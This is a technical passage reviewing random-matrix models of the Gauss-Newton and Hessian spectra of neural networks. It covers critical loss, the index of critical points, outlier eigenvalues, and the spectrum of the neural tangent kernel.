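More ordinary activations can also come fairly close. The paper's shifted leaky ReLU family has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope $-\alpha$ for negative ones, before scaling. By the formulas above, its ratio drops from 1.74 at $\alpha = 0$ to about 1.20 at $\alpha \approx 0.57$, where the function is a lopsided V. For another family, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha^2x)$ scaled to $\eta = 1$, the ratio falls from 2.36 at $\alpha = 1$ to about 1.51 near $\alpha = 2.1$, where the function is much steeper around zero.

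The linear network looks worse when its zero eigenvalues are counted. Gradient descent never moves along the corresponding eigenvectors, so these eigenvalues do not slow it down, and Zhao and colleagues leave them out for this reason. If we also leave them out of $m_2/m_1^2$, the remaining eigenvalues have mean 2 and second moment 6, so the ratio is 1.5, which is better than for the shifted ReLU or the error function.

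The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest nonzero one gives the opposite ranking. In the linear network, nonzero eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to zero as $n$ grows, so this ratio is unbounded. Between the edges of the bulk, it is about 87 for the error function and 24 for the shifted ReLU. Zhao and colleagues used this ratio to study networks with random weights on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after whitening the inputs (transforming them linearly to have identity covariance). As they varied the activation from linear to ReLU by reducing its slope for negative inputs, the conditioning seemed to improve consistently. So there is some evidence from real images that nonlinearity helps, but it does so by removing the very smallest nonzero eigenvalues rather than by making the spectrum more even overall.

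### How well the formula fits simulations

Pennington and Worah computed the eigenvalues of $G$ for random networks of width 128, with a linear activation and with the error function. The histograms follow the predicted curves closely over the whole range.

The agreement is worse near the lower edge. For the error function, they compared widths of 16, 32, 64 and 128 in the region below 0.5 and found that the measured density approaches the limit only slowly. They caution that simulations of small networks may misrepresent large ones. The derivation above suggests that the neglected terms are the cause. They shift a typical eigenvalue by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.09 at width 128. That hardly matters for eigenvalues between 1 and 7, but the whole lower half of this spectrum lies between 0.086 and 0.312, where a shift of that size smears out both peaks.

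In their other experiment, a "teacher" network with random weights generated targets for $2^{17}$ Gaussian inputs, and they added noise of standard deviation $s = 10^{-3}$ to each target. A "student" network of the same width, $2^7 = 128$, started with exactly the teacher's weights and took a single gradient step, with the step size chosen to lower the loss as much as possible. Across the leaky ReLU and error-function families, the loss reduction followed $m_2/m_1^2$ closely as $\alpha$ varied. They suggest that the theory may therefore predict the training efficiency of actual networks.

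A short calculation shows that this experiment could hardly have come out differently. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) shows that at the global optimum of a teacher-student problem, the Hessian equals the expected Fisher matrix. With noise this small, the student starts almost exactly there, so the loss is nearly quadratic with curvature $NG$, where $N$ is the number of examples and the loss is a sum over them. The errors are pure noise, which makes the gradient $\gamma$ a random vector with covariance $s^2NG$. The best step along the gradient lowers a quadratic loss by $\|\gamma\|^4/(2\gamma^\top NG\gamma)$. In a large network, $\|\gamma\|^2$ is close to $s^2NPm_1$ and $\gamma^\top NG\gamma$ is close to $s^2N^2Pm_2$, so the reduction is

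$$\frac{s^2P}{2}\cdot\frac{m_1^2}{m_2}.$$

For 32,768 parameters, the first factor is 0.0164. At a ratio of 1.2, the predicted reduction is 0.0137, and the measured values for the leaky ReLU family are around 0.012 to 0.013. The experiment confirms the formula for the two moments at width 128. It provides little evidence about training, because the data are synthetic, the errors have no structure to learn, and the weights are still random, as the theorem assumes.

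The paper's three reviewers raised this issue in 2018. One was very impressed by the result but suspected that the weights would stop being Gaussian very early in training, as structure emerged and their mean moved away from zero. That reviewer asked for experiments on how the weights evolve, and asked whether the proof could handle weights with some structure in their mean or variance. Another objected that the paper had no simulations that violated the assumptions even slightly, and concluded that the results had limited value. The third found the empirical evaluation too narrow. The main text of the published paper contains no spectrum of a trained network.

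The reviewer asked about structured weights. For a linear network whose inputs have identity covariance, the eigenvalues are exactly $a+b$ for any $W_1$ and $W_2$, trained or not, where $a$ and $b$ are the squared singular values of the actual matrices.

Suppose training gives the entries of $W_2$ a mean of 0.04 at width 128, less than half their standard deviation of 0.088. This adds a rank-one matrix with singular value $128\times0.04 = 5.12$, which raises the largest squared singular value of $W_2$ from about 4 to about 28. If $W_1$ is still random, each of the 128 values of $b$ pairs with this larger value, so $G$ acquires 128 eigenvalues between roughly 28 and 32, whereas the random-weight formula predicts a maximum of 8. The other 99% of the eigenvalues hardly change.

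## A random-matrix model of the full Hessian

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so its spectrum cannot show whether a critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) is a minimum or a saddle, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. Negative curvature can only come from the residual matrix $R$, which grows with the prediction errors. In *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, Pennington and Bahri (2017) modelled both matrices as random and calculated the spectrum of their sum. This gave them the index of a critical point, the share of eigenvalues that are negative, as a function of the loss there.

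The earlier paper *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) assumed that every path from input to output carries its own independent Gaussian input. Under this assumption, the loss becomes the energy of a spherical spin glass, which is a random polynomial in weights confined to a sphere. Granziol points out that this model implies a semicircle distribution for the eigenvalues of the whole Hessian.

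### Four assumptions

Pennington and Bahri use the same network as Pennington and Worah, with width $n$ throughout and squared loss, but with a finite number of examples. Two numbers describe its situation. One is $\varphi = P/(NC)$, the number of parameters divided by the number of output values to fit, which equals $2n/N$ here. (It has nothing to do with the activation $\phi$.) The other is $\epsilon = L/C$, the loss per output, or half the mean squared error. The primary assumptions are:

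1. $G$ and $R$ are freely independent. Roughly, their eigenvectors have no preferred orientation relative to each other.
2. The prediction errors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $2\epsilon$.
3. The entries of the data are independent Gaussians.
4. The weights are independent Gaussians.

The assumption about the errors also has to replace the condition that the gradient is zero. Each component of the gradient is an average over many independent errors, so it tends to zero as the dataset grows, but the squared norm of the whole gradient does not. A component has variance $2\epsilon/N$ times the matching diagonal entry of $G$, so if the mean eigenvalue of $G$ is 1, the expected squared norm is $2\epsilon P/N = 2\varphi L$. At $\varphi = 1/4$, this is half the loss. A true critical point satisfies $\sum_n J_n^\top r_n = 0$, which is $P$ linear conditions on the errors, so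 the errors there cannot be fully independent of the Jacobian that makes up $G$.

### Adding the two spectra

The eigenvalues of the sum of two matrices depend on the matrices' eigenvectors as well as their eigenvalues. In the two-parameter example $f = aw$ with target 0, $G$ and $R$ have the same eigenvectors, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are the sums $2+1$ and $0-1$.

*Partial freeness of random matrices* (Chen, Van Voorhis and Edelman, 2012) compares two ways of adding two large matrices, each with half its eigenvalues equal to 1 and half equal to −1. If the matrices have the same eigenvectors and their eigenvalues are paired at random, the sum has eigenvalues −2, 0 and 2 in proportions 1:2:1. In free addition, a uniformly random rotation relates one matrix's eigenvectors to the other's, and the eigenvalues of the sum fill the interval from −2 to 2 with density $1/(\pi\sqrt{4-x^2})$.

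Two matrices are asymptotically free if the average eigenvalue tends to zero for every product that alternates between polynomials in one matrix and polynomials in the other, where each polynomial has average eigenvalue zero. Independent entries do not guarantee this, because such matrices can keep correlations between their eigenbases, according to *Introduction to Random Matrices* (2017). Two independent diagonal matrices, for example, always share their eigenvectors. In *Free Probability Theory*, Speicher (2009) states a theorem that a Wigner matrix is asymptotically free from any independent matrix whose eigenvalues stay bounded. The theorem does not cover a real network, where $R$ and $G$ depend on the same weights and inputs.

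For free matrices, the calculation uses the R-transform. The Stieltjes transform gives $g$ as a function of $z$. Invert it to get $z$ as a function of $g$, and subtract $1/g$:

$$\mathcal{R}(g) = z(g) - \frac1g.$$

The R-transform of a sum of freely independent matrices is the sum of their R-transforms, just as the logarithms of the Fourier transforms of their distributions add when independent random numbers are summed.

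The semicircle law satisfies $g = 1/(z-\sigma^2g)$, so $z = \sigma^2g + 1/g$ and its R-transform is $\sigma^2g$. For the Marchenko-Pastur law, start with a $p\times p$ matrix whose only nonzero eigenvalue is $a$. Its Stieltjes transform is

$$g = \frac1z + \frac1p\cdot\frac{a}{z(z-a)},$$

and solving for $z$ to first order in $1/p$ gives the R-transform $\frac1p\cdot\frac{a}{1-ag}$. A Wishart matrix $XX^\top/n$ with unit variance is a sum of $n$ such matrices, one for each column of $X$. Each column has squared length close to $p$, so $a = p/n = c$. The columns point in random directions, so their R-transforms add up to

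$$\frac np\cdot\frac{c}{1-cg} = \frac{1}{1-cg}.$$

### When negative eigenvalues appear

In their basic model, Pennington and Bahri take $G$ to be a Wishart matrix with $c = \varphi$ and mean eigenvalue 1, and $R$ to be a Wigner matrix with variance $2\epsilon$. Adding the two R-transforms gives

$$z = \frac1g + \frac{1}{1-\varphi g} + 2\epsilon g,$$

and clearing the denominators gives a cubic equation for $g$:

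$$2\epsilon\varphi\,g^3 - (2\epsilon+\varphi z)\,g^2 + (z+\varphi-1)\,g - 1 = 0.$$

At a real value $z = \lambda$ inside the spectrum, two of the three roots are complex, and the one in the lower half-plane gives the spectral density.

At zero loss, only the Marchenko-Pastur law remains. For $\varphi = 1/4$, it lies between 0.25 and 2.25. Raising the loss widens the spectrum and pushes its lower edge towards zero. To find when the edge arrives there, note that $g$ is real and negative to the left of the spectrum and write $g = -1/u$. Then

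$$z = \frac{u}{u+\varphi} - u - \frac{2\epsilon}{u}.$$

As $u$ falls from infinity, $z$ rises from minus infinity until it reaches the lower edge, which is the maximum of this expression. The edge is positive if some $u$ makes $z$ positive, so the critical loss is

$$\epsilon_c = \frac12\max_{u>0}\frac{u^2(1-\varphi-u)}{u+\varphi} = \frac{1}{16}\Big(1-20\varphi-8\varphi^2+(1+8\varphi)^{3/2}\Big).$$

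At $\varphi = 1/4$, this is about 0.0435. The semicircle by itself then extends down to −0.59, while the smallest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is only 0.25. The sum still has no negative eigenvalues, because the most negative directions of $R$ do not line up with the flattest directions of $G$.

Every critical point in the model is a minimum when the loss is below $\epsilon_c$. Above $\epsilon_c$, the index (the fraction of negative eigenvalues) rises slowly at first. Solving the cubic at $\varphi = 1/4$ gives an index of 0.4% at a loss of 0.05, 4% at $2\epsilon_c$, and 23% at a loss of 0.5. As the loss grows further, the semicircle dominates the spectrum and the index approaches one half.

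When the network has more parameters than output values to fit, $\varphi$ exceeds 1 and no value of $u$ works, so the critical loss is zero. A fraction $1-1/\varphi$ of the Gauss-Newton matrix's eigenvalues are then zero, and any nonzero error, however small, makes about half of these negative in the full Hessian, so all minima would fit the data perfectly.

Just above the critical loss, the index follows a power law:

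$$\alpha \approx \alpha_0(\varphi)\left(\frac{\epsilon-\epsilon_c}{\epsilon_c}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The exponent is 3/2 because the spectral density near the lower edge grows as the square root of the distance from the edge. If the edge lies a distance $d$ below zero, integrating the density from the edge to zero gives a share of negative eigenvalues proportional to $d^{3/2}$, and $d$ grows in proportion to $\epsilon-\epsilon_c$. At $\varphi = 1/4$, $\alpha_0$ is about 0.075. The law is accurate only near the critical loss. At twice that loss it gives 7.5%, nearly double the exact figure.

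This exponent depends little on the details of the model. Bao, Erdős and Schnelli (2018), in *On the support of the free additive convolution*, proved that square-root edges appear in free sums of a broad class of spectra, including semicircle and Marchenko-Pastur laws. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, had already found the same exponent for random Gaussian landscapes, which involve no neural network. In those landscapes, the Hessian's spectrum is a semicircle that shifts left without changing shape as the energy rises, and the index just above the threshold is $\frac{4\sqrt2}{3\pi}\,|(\epsilon-\epsilon_c)/\epsilon_c|^{3/2}$.

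### The residual matrix of a ReLU network

A Wigner matrix ignores the structure of the actual residual matrix, so Pennington and Bahri also derived a more faithful version for ReLU networks. The output is linear in $W_2$, and away from its kinks it is also linear in $W_1$. Second derivatives within one layer are therefore zero. The only nonzero ones pair a weight into a hidden unit with a weight out of the same unit, so $R$ splits into $n$ blocks, one per hidden unit:

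$$R_k = \frac1N\sum_{i:\,h_k(x_i)>0}\begin{pmatrix}0 & x_ir_i^\top\\ r_ix_i^\top & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum runs over the examples on which unit $k$ is active. Flipping the sign of the outgoing half of an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-\lambda$, so the residual spectrum is exactly symmetric about zero for any weights and data.

The rank-one rule from the Marchenko-Pastur calculation gives the rest of the spectrum. Each active example contributes a matrix with two nonzero eigenvalues, $\pm\|x_i\|\|r_i\|/N$. Under the Gaussian assumptions these are close to $\pm a$ with $a = \varphi\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. About $N/2$ examples are active, and each block has size $2n$, so the R-transform is

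$$\mathcal{R}_R(g) = \frac{N}{4n}\left(\frac{a}{1-ag}-\frac{a}{1+ag}\right) = \frac{\epsilon\varphi g}{2-\epsilon^{\phantom1}\!\varphi^2g^2}.$$

When $\varphi$ is small, each block is a sum of many small pieces, and the formula reduces to $\epsilon\varphi g/2$, the R-transform of a semicircle. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) notes that the semicircle law can be regarded as the central limit theorem of free random variables, and this limit is an instance of it. For larger $\varphi$, the spectrum has a sharper peak and longer tails. Its density at zero is $1/\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ times that of a semicircle with the same variance, a factor of 1.15 at $\varphi = 1/4$ and 3.2 at $\varphi = 0.9$.

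The change of scale matters more than the change of shape. The variance of the residual eigenvalues is now $\epsilon\varphi/2$ instead of $2\epsilon$, which makes it 16 times smaller at $\varphi = 1/4$. If $G$ stays a Wishart matrix with mean eigenvalue 1, the critical loss rises from 0.0435 to about 0.63. The critical loss also depends on the scale chosen for $G$, since halving all the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues divides it by four in either version. A single predicted value of the critical loss is therefore a weak test of the model, and how the critical loss varies with $\varphi$ is a better one.

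### Tests on small networks

Pennington and Bahri tested free independence by rotating one of the matrices. If $Q$ is a uniformly random rotation, $QRQ^\top$ has the same eigenvalues as $R$, but its eigenvectors are unrelated to those of $G$. The spectrum of $G + QRQ^\top$ therefore shows what free addition would give, whatever the shapes of the spectra of $G$ and $R$. They compared it with the spectrum of $G + R$ for a ReLU autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) with 20 hidden units, trained on 150 images of 4 by 4 pixels. The two spectra differed only slightly.

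This is good evidence for the addition rule in a trained network of that size. It is weaker evidence that the matrices are free. Chen and colleagues note that most pairs of matrices are not, yet free addition can approximate their sums surprisingly well. The resolution is also limited near the critical loss. This autoencoder has 640 weights and 2,400 output values to fit, so $\varphi$ is about 0.27. An index of 0.4% would amount to two or three eigenvalues, which are easy to miss in a histogram of 640.

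The Marchenko-Pastur law did worse. In a network with 16 hidden units, before any training, the measured Gauss-Newton spectrum had a heavy tail, whereas the law ends sharply, at 2.25 times the mean when $\varphi = 1/4$. So the failure does not come from training: the Jacobian's entries depend on one another even when the weights are random. (Granziol later found that neither the Marchenko-Pastur law nor the semicircle fits its counterpart in a much larger trained network.)

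Pennington and Bahri measured the index by running about 50,000 searches for critical points in small tanh networks, at several values of $\varphi$. Gradient descent on the loss would find almost only minima, so they instead minimised the squared norm of the gradient, which is also zero at saddles. For each $\varphi$, the 3/2-power law fitted the points of small index well, with both $\alpha_0$ and $\epsilon_c$ as free parameters.

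The exponent of 3/2 could have failed to fit, since Bray and Dean report that most simulations of glass-forming liquids find a clear linear relation between index and energy, for indices up to about 0.1. A good fit therefore suggests that the lower edge of the Hessian's bulk has a square-root shape and moves steadily with the loss. It is weak evidence about the matrices that make up the Hessian, because a semicircle that shifts in the same way gives the same exponent.

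The searches also may not have reached critical points. The gradient of $\frac12\|\nabla L\|^2$ is $H\nabla L$, which is zero at a critical point but also wherever a nonzero gradient lies in the Hessian's null space. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call such points gradient-flat. They ran a Newton-type search, which can stall at the same points, 100 times on an autoencoder with two hidden layers, using 10,000 images of 4 by 4 pixels. Only 14% of the runs ended with a squared gradient norm below $10^{-10}$, their cutoff for a likely critical point. Another 28% ended above the cutoff in a gradient-flat region.

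Pennington and Bahri accepted points with a squared norm below $10^{-6}$. In the experiment by Frye and colleagues, that cutoff falls in the middle of the values for failed searches. When they plotted loss against index for the flattest point on each run, they got the same kind of convex curve that earlier work had reported for critical points. The few likely critical points instead all had the loss of a network with every parameter set to zero, and a low but nonzero index. This does not prove that Pennington and Bahri's searches failed in the same way, because the networks and search methods differ, but it does show that a convex curve of loss against index is poor evidence that the points on it are critical.

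Frye and colleagues also found a bad local minimum in an over-parameterised network, which the random-matrix model rules out for $\varphi > 1$.

### The predicted and measured critical loss

The critical losses measured from the fits at each $\varphi$ lie close to $\frac12(1-\varphi)^2$. Both versions of the model predict a much faster decline as $\varphi$ approaches 1. In this limit, the maximum in the formula for $\epsilon_c$ is close to the maximum of $u^2(1-\varphi-u)$, which is $\frac{4}{27}(1-\varphi)^3$, so the predicted critical loss vanishes as $\frac{2}{27}(1-\varphi)^3$. The same argument with the ReLU residual matrix gives $\frac{8}{27}(1-\varphi)^3$.

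The table evaluates the formulas, with the mean eigenvalue of $G$ set to 1.

| $\varphi$ | Predicted, semicircle residual | Predicted, ReLU residual | Fit to measurements, $\frac12(1-\varphi)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0435 | 0.63 | 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 0.0113 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.0013 | 0.0063 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.00008 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

From the top row to the bottom, the measured critical loss falls by a factor of 56, against about 570 for the semicircle version and 1,900 for the ReLU version. A different fixed scale for $G$ would multiply a whole column by one number, so it cannot repair the mismatch. (The ReLU column is only a rough guide here, because the searches used tanh networks.)

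Replacing the Marchenko-Pastur law with a more realistic Gauss-Newton spectrum may not help either. For a semicircle residual and any spectrum of $G$ with smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$, the free-addition rule gives

$$2\epsilon_c = \max_{0<\omega<\lambda_{\min}}\frac{\omega}{\text{average of }1/(\lambda_j-\omega)}.$$

The smallest eigenvalues dominate the average, so a heavy upper tail has little direct effect on it. If the bulk of the spectrum also reaches closer to zero than the Marchenko-Pastur law allows, the predicted critical loss falls, and near $\varphi = 1$ that prediction is already far too low.

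The assumption of independent errors is more likely to be the problem. Training has at least used the network's parameters to reduce the errors, and how far it can reduce them depends on the targets, which the model leaves out. Pennington and Bahri's task was memorisation, which can be compared with ordinary linear regression. Fitting $P$ coefficients to $NC$ pure-noise targets of unit variance removes a fraction $\varphi$ of the squared error and leaves an expected loss of $\frac12(1-\varphi)$. The networks reached a lower loss. At $\varphi = 1/4$, the measured formula gives 0.281 and regression gives 0.375. Pennington and Bahri left the reason for the extra factor of $1-\varphi$ as an open problem.

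## Dropping the assumptions one at a time in random networks

Pennington and Bahri measured the heavy tail before training, which shows that a random-matrix formula can fail for reasons unrelated to learning. Pennington and Worah's formula assumes as many outputs as hidden units, an activation with zero mean, unlimited Gaussian data, squared loss and a single hidden layer. Changing one assumption at a time while keeping the weights random shows which features of the predicted spectrum depend on each.

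### Few outputs

A classifier for ten classes has ten outputs, however wide its hidden layer is. Let $k$ be the number of outputs and $n$ the width of the input and hidden layers, and let the entries of $W_2$ keep their variance of $1/n$. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, write out the first-layer part of the Hessian for a ReLU network with squared loss. It equals the first-layer block of the Gauss-Newton matrix, because the output of a ReLU network has no second derivatives within a layer. For a general activation and unlimited data, the piece of the Gauss-Newton block that couples the weights into hidden unit $a$ with the weights into hidden unit $b$ is

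$$\Big(\sum_{c=1}^k (W_2)_{ca}(W_2)_{cb}\Big)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(h_a)\,\phi'(h_b)\,xx^\top\big].$$

When $a = b$, the sum has $k$ terms with mean $1/n$, so it is about $k/n$, and the expectation has a trace of about $\eta' n$. Summing over all $n$ hidden units gives a total trace of about $k\eta' n$. The block has $n^2$ eigenvalues, so their mean is about $\eta' k/n$. None of them is negative, so the share above any threshold $t$ is at most about $\eta' k/(nt)$. The output layer has only $kn$ parameters, so when $k$ is much smaller than $n$, most eigenvalues of the whole matrix shrink at least as fast as $k/n$.

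In the "linear plus noise" argument for the square network, about $2kn$ eigenvalues stay of order one. The other $n^2-kn$ belong to changes $\Delta_1$ of the first layer for which $W_2\Delta_1 = 0$. These changes do not affect the linear part of the network, so only the varying part of the activation's slope contributes to the curvature, which averages $(k/n)(\eta'-\zeta)$ in these directions. The table gives the values for the error function at $n = 1{,}000$.

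| Outputs $k$ | Share of eigenvalues in the low group | Average position of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 0.156 |
| 100 | 82% | 0.031 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.0031 |

In the square network the low group is empty, and the bulk starts at 0.086. That gap above zero exists only because the network has as many outputs as hidden units. With ten outputs, nearly all the eigenvalues lie far below 0.086, and they approach zero as the network gets wider. For small $k$ they also scatter around their average, because the sum of $k$ squared weights varies from one hidden unit to the next. (Giving $W_2$ a variance of $1/k$ would remove the factor $k/n$, but the variance of the outputs would then grow like $n/k$.)

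### Many classes and the blocks of the Hessian

The same sum over outputs determines how strongly two different hidden units interact. For $a \neq b$ its terms have random signs, so its size is about $\sqrt k/n$, which is $\sqrt k$ times smaller than the diagonal value $k/n$. Dong and colleagues proved this for random ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden units, as the input dimension $d$ and the number of examples $N$ grow in proportion.

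The size of a block here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the first layer, the ratio of an off-diagonal block's size to a diagonal one's falls like $1/\sqrt C$ as the number of classes $C$ grows, under both squared loss and cross-entropy. For squared loss and $d = N$, the limiting ratio is about 20% for 10 classes and 2% for 1,000. In the output layer, the blocks that couple different classes are exactly zero under squared loss. Under cross-entropy, their ratio to the diagonal blocks falls like $1/C$, because the softmax weight is $p_ip_j$ in an off-diagonal block and $p_i(1-p_i)$ in a diagonal one.

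In 2004, Collobert saw a nearly block-diagonal Hessian in a two-class problem and attributed it to cross-entropy. Dong and colleagues found the pattern under both losses in an untrained network with 8 hidden units and the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset, so cross-entropy cannot be the only cause.

A matrix with small off-diagonal blocks can still have eigenvalues far from those of its diagonal blocks. In the square network, the diagonal entries of $W_2^\top W_2$ are all close to 1 and the off-diagonal entries are about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. But each row has $n-1$ of these small entries, and together they spread the eigenvalues over the interval from 0 to 4. Dong and colleagues avoid this accumulation by keeping the number of hidden units fixed while $C$ grows, and they treat block structure and spectrum as separate subjects.

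### An activation with a non-zero mean

Pennington and Worah subtract the mean of the ReLU, but networks in practice use the plain function. The effect of keeping the mean is easiest to see in the output layer, where the Gauss-Newton matrix contains the same $n\times n$ block $\mathbb{E}[\phi(h)\phi(h)^\top]$ for each output. If every hidden unit has mean activation $\bar\phi$, this block gains the term $\bar\phi^2\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The only nonzero eigenvalue of this term is $\bar\phi^2 n$, so the Gauss-Newton matrix gains one large eigenvalue per output, which grows in proportion to the width.

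For the ReLU, $\bar\phi^2 = 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$. A network with 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs has ten eigenvalues near 159, while its bulk ends at about 1.4. Moving along each of the ten eigenvectors raises all the weights into one output together, which shifts that output by a similar amount on every input. The outlier of the optimal quadratic activation also came from a shift in the mean output, but it did not grow with the width.

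Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, reached the same conclusion without random-matrix theory and for any fixed depth. Their mean-field method follows a few averages from layer to layer in the limit of infinite width: the mean squared activity of a layer, the overlap between its activities on two different inputs, and the same two quantities for the gradients that flow backwards. For one hidden layer, no biases and uncorrelated inputs, their formulas reduce to

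$$\text{mean eigenvalue} \approx (\eta+\eta')\frac kn,\qquad \lambda_{\max}\approx n\left[\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\bar\phi^2+\frac{\eta+\eta'}{N}\right].$$

The first formula agrees with the trace calculation for few outputs. The second gives $\bar\phi^2n$ when the number of examples is large. (Here $\eta$ is the mean square of the activation with its mean included, which is ½ for the plain ReLU.)

Karakida and colleagues calculate the maximum eigenvalue, which the random-matrix formula misses, as well as the mean and second moment. They don't calculate the density, so the formula is still needed for that. The outliers can dominate a summary statistic that seems to describe the bulk. In the ReLU example, the ratio $m_2/m_1^2$, which Pennington and Worah used to measure how unequal the eigenvalues are, is about 2,500. It falls to about 50 when the activation's mean is removed, and ten eigenvalues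 among a million account for the difference.

Biases have the same effect, even with an odd activation such as tanh. A bias gives each hidden unit a nonzero average activity across inputs, so the activities on two different inputs overlap. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, computed the spectra of 100 random tanh networks with two hidden layers of width 200, ten outputs, biases and 100 Gaussian inputs. The eigenvalue histogram has two separate groups, and deleting each network's ten largest eigenvalues removes the upper one. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the width, the next-largest eigenvalue grows no faster than the square root of the width.

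Subtracting each output's mean over the data also eliminates the outliers. This works because their eigenvectors span the same space as the average gradients of the individual outputs, and the subtraction replaces the second moment of the gradients with their covariance. In numerical experiments by Karakida and colleagues, the largest remaining eigenvalue no longer grew with the width.

Under cross-entropy, the softmax weights $\mathrm{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^\top$ enter the matrix and spread the outliers apart. Karakida and colleagues count $C$ eigenvalues that grow with the width, one per class. Only $C-1$ of them can grow in proportion to the width, because the loss has no curvature along a shift common to all outputs. The square-root bound from Karakida and colleagues applies to the remaining directions. An untrained random network with ten classes should therefore already have nine outliers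 that grow in proportion to the width.

### Finite data

With $N$ examples and a single output, the Gauss-Newton matrix has at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues, which it shares with the neural tangent kernel up to scale. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) derives the kernel's spectrum for a one-hidden-layer network with Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension $n_0$ and the width $n_1$ all grow in proportion. The paper divides the gradients by the square root of the width, so when $n_0 = n_1 = n$, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix are $n/N$ times those of the kernel.

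The kernel is the sum of a part $K_1$ from the first layer and a part $K_2$ from the second. The entry of $K_1$ for two examples is the inner product of the inputs, divided by $n_0$, times an average over hidden units of $(W_2)_a^2\,\phi'(h_a)\phi'(h_a')$, where $h_a$ and $h_a'$ are the signals into unit $a$ on the two examples. (In this normalisation the entries of $W_2$ have a variance of order one, taken here as 1.) Replace each slope by its mean $\sqrt\zeta$ plus a fluctuation. The means contribute $\zeta X^\top X/n_0$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. For two different examples, the fluctuations average out to about $1/\sqrt{n_1}$, and the inner product of the inputs is itself only about $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, so their product is of order $1/N$. Random entries that small in an $N\times N$ matrix have a vanishing effect on the spectrum. On the diagonal, the fluctuations do not average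 out, and they contribute their variance, $\eta'-\zeta$. The result is

$$K_1 \approx (\eta'-\zeta)\,I + \frac{\zeta}{n_0}X^\top X.$$

The identity term shifts the entire bulk of the kernel's spectrum away from zero, and the second-layer part cannot shift it back because it has no negative eigenvalues. The spectrum of the second-layer part follows from treating the hidden activities as a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise, as in the square network. For a hidden layer much wider than the dataset, $K_2$ tends to $(\eta-\zeta)I+\zeta X^\top X/n_0$, so the spectrum of the full kernel is a stretched and shifted Marchenko-Pastur law. With as many examples as input dimensions, this spectrum runs from 0.40 to 7.71 for the error function and from 1.00 to 6.87 for the shifted ReLU.

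So a network with a single output can have a clear gap above zero, although the gap vanishes with unlimited data. The two results apply to different amounts of data. The approximation for $K_1$ discards off-diagonal entries of size about $1/n$, which can move the eigenvalues of an $N\times N$ matrix by about $\sqrt N/n$. This shift is negligible when $N$ is comparable to $n$, but not when $N$ approaches $n^2$, which is roughly the number of weights. Benigni and Paquette's theorem covers the case where $N$ is on the scale of $n^2$.

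Adlam and Pennington checked their results using the test error of regression with the kernel, which depends on the kernel's spectrum, rather than comparing eigenvalue histograms. In simulations with 24,000 examples and networks of varying width, the test error peaks when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples. It has another bump when the width is close to the number of examples, where their theory applies and agrees with the simulations. They attribute this bump to $K_2$, whose rank cannot exceed the width.

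*Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) extended the theory to any fixed depth and to inputs with a general covariance, provided that different inputs are nearly perpendicular. The kernel spectrum again contains an identity term, which for one hidden layer is the same $\eta'-\zeta$. The limiting density is the same for any fixed number of outputs. In a random network with five hidden layers of width 6,000 and 3,000 Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalue histogram closely follows the predicted curve.

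They also tried real inputs, 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The predicted curve matched the tangent kernel's spectrum closely, but only after they removed the images' ten leading principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most. The theory fitted the conjugate kernel, which contains the inner products of the last hidden layer's activities, even without this step. Raw images have large inner products with one another, so the off-diagonal fluctuations in the first-layer part of the tangent kernel are no longer small. Low-rank structure in the data can therefore make the predicted bulk inaccurate as well as add outliers, even in an untrained network.

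Fan and Wang also trained one network, with three hidden layers of width 800, to learn the output of a single neuron from 1,000 examples. Training stretched the bulk beyond the prediction for random weights and produced large outliers in both kernels. The first two eigenvectors of the trained conjugate kernel explained 96% of the variance of the labels.

### Structured inputs and other losses

In the mean-field formulas, correlation between inputs makes the outliers larger. With uncorrelated inputs, the outliers come from the output layer alone. Suppose instead that any two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 (an inner product equal to half their squared length), as can happen when all pixel values are positive. In the ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units and many examples, the output layer then contributes about 304 to each outlier instead of 159, and the first layer adds another 167, so the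 largest eigenvalue almost triples, to about 471.

Exact results for structured inputs and arbitrary losses exist for a much smaller model. Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, analyse a single neuron with weight vector $w$, whose loss on an example depends on the input $x$ only through $h = w^\top x$. Its Hessian is

$$H = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell''(y_i,\,w^\top x_i)\;x_ix_i^\top,$$

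where $\ell''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to $h$. This is a sample covariance matrix in which each example has its own weight. The inputs are Gaussian with any mean and covariance, and the labels depend on $x$ through a second, "true" weight vector $w_*$. The vector $w$ can be any fixed vector, but it must not depend on the training data, so the theorems do not describe the end of training.

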